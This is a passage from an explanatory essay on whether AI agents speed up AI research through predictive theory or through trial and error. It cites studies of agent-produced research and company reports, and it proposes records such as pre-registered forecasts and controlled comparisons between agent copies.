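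AI could also be contributing to research even if the pace of progress is steady, because research effort has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, effort would have to roughly triple every year. If automation supplied that growth, progress would continue at the same pace instead of slowing.

### Do agents produce research that experts accept?

None of these measures shows whether agents can do a whole piece of research well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not have seen, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but these researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with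 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the result fits what the companies report about their own work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An agent that can build any experiment may still choose the wrong one or misinterpret its results, and a predictive theory depends on getting both right.

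### How much of this involves theory?

The companies don't report how much of their progress comes from theory. OpenAI divides its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Theory could fall under designing or analysing, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention theoretical work or predictions made before a run. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the agents' output, measured in tokens. Token counts may understate theory's contribution, though, because a short derivation could make a thousand runs unnecessary.

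Anthropic's closest published measure is of research judgement. According to gentic.news, the company compared its best model's choice of next step in a research session with the human researcher's, and the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a substantial improvement in a kind of prediction before trial. But a model can choose well between two steps without being able to predict the result of either in numbers, just as the predictor that Wen and colleagues trained could pick winning ideas without a theory.

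Anthropic gave METR "forecasts of a future model's metrics", along with internal data on algorithmic efficiency. The public report doesn't include how Anthropic makes these forecasts or how accurate they are. They could come from fitted scaling laws, a derivation or the judgement of experienced staff. McCandlish says Anthropic withheld the details of what drives the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Theory may therefore contribute more than outsiders can see.

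The work the companies describe looks like automated labour. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, and OpenAI emphasises code, experiments and troubleshooting. AlphaEvolve, the best-documented case of AI improving a major company's training, worked by trial and error. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects AI to advance AI research through persistence and many easy discoveries, as it has in mathematics. Progress of that kind doesn't need a theory of deep learning either.

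There is also some indirect evidence against a compounding gain from theory so far. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A theory that made later discoveries easier should slow that rise in cost. Theory may already have done so, but nobody knows how fast costs would have risen without it.

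### What would a company have to record?

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending, what share of contributions AI systems make and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Those figures would help show whether AI research is accelerating. They would not show whether an agent derived a design from theory or found it by trial and error, so a company would need additional records.

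The simplest test is to register a forecast before each run. Researchers or agents would record the expected loss or benchmark score, a margin of error, the forecasting method, whether a person or an AI system made the forecast, and what a fitted curve predicts. If a theory and the curve were equally good, the theory would be closer to the result in at least 32 of 50 runs only about 3% of the time. The runs must include new designs, because a fitted curve can often predict the result of a familiar one.

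A company should also count trials per accepted improvement and record where each idea came from. But a higher success rate doesn't always mean less compute per improvement. Suppose a search uses 2,000 units of compute on 2,000 trials and finds 40 improvements, while a theory leads to 10 improvements in 100 trials. The theory's success rate is 10%, against 2% for the search. But if AI systems used 500 units to derive the theory and 100 to test it, each improvement took 60 units, compared with 50 for the search. The theory would still be the better use of compute if its improvements were larger, or if researchers could reuse it without deriving it again.

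Even good records can't show whether theory caused progress if theorists choose the easier problems. The Decoder reports METR's view that measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would take a controlled experiment with the same people working with and without it. This is hard to organise with people but much easier with agents. A company could start identical copies of an agent on the same problems with the same compute, and give only half of them the theory's predictions. The difference between the two groups' results would measure the theory's contribution.

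Repeating the experiment would help distinguish a one-off gain from a compounding one. If agents with the theory found twice as many improvements as agents without it, and still found twice as many a year later on harder problems, the theory's advantage would be steady. If the ratio rose to three and then four as AI systems extended the theory, the advantage would be growing as the software improved. The agents without the theory would also have to use the newer models, or the company would credit the theory with improvements that came from better agents.

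For large models, it would be most useful to record how often a change that works on a proxy also works at full scale, and how much larger the full model was. Full-size runs are rare, so the evidence would build up slowly. If seven of ten changes that worked on a proxy also worked at full scale, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Tests on medium-sized models would narrow that range sooner. The company should also try a random sample of the ideas that failed on proxies, because otherwise it wouldn't know how many good designs it had rejected.
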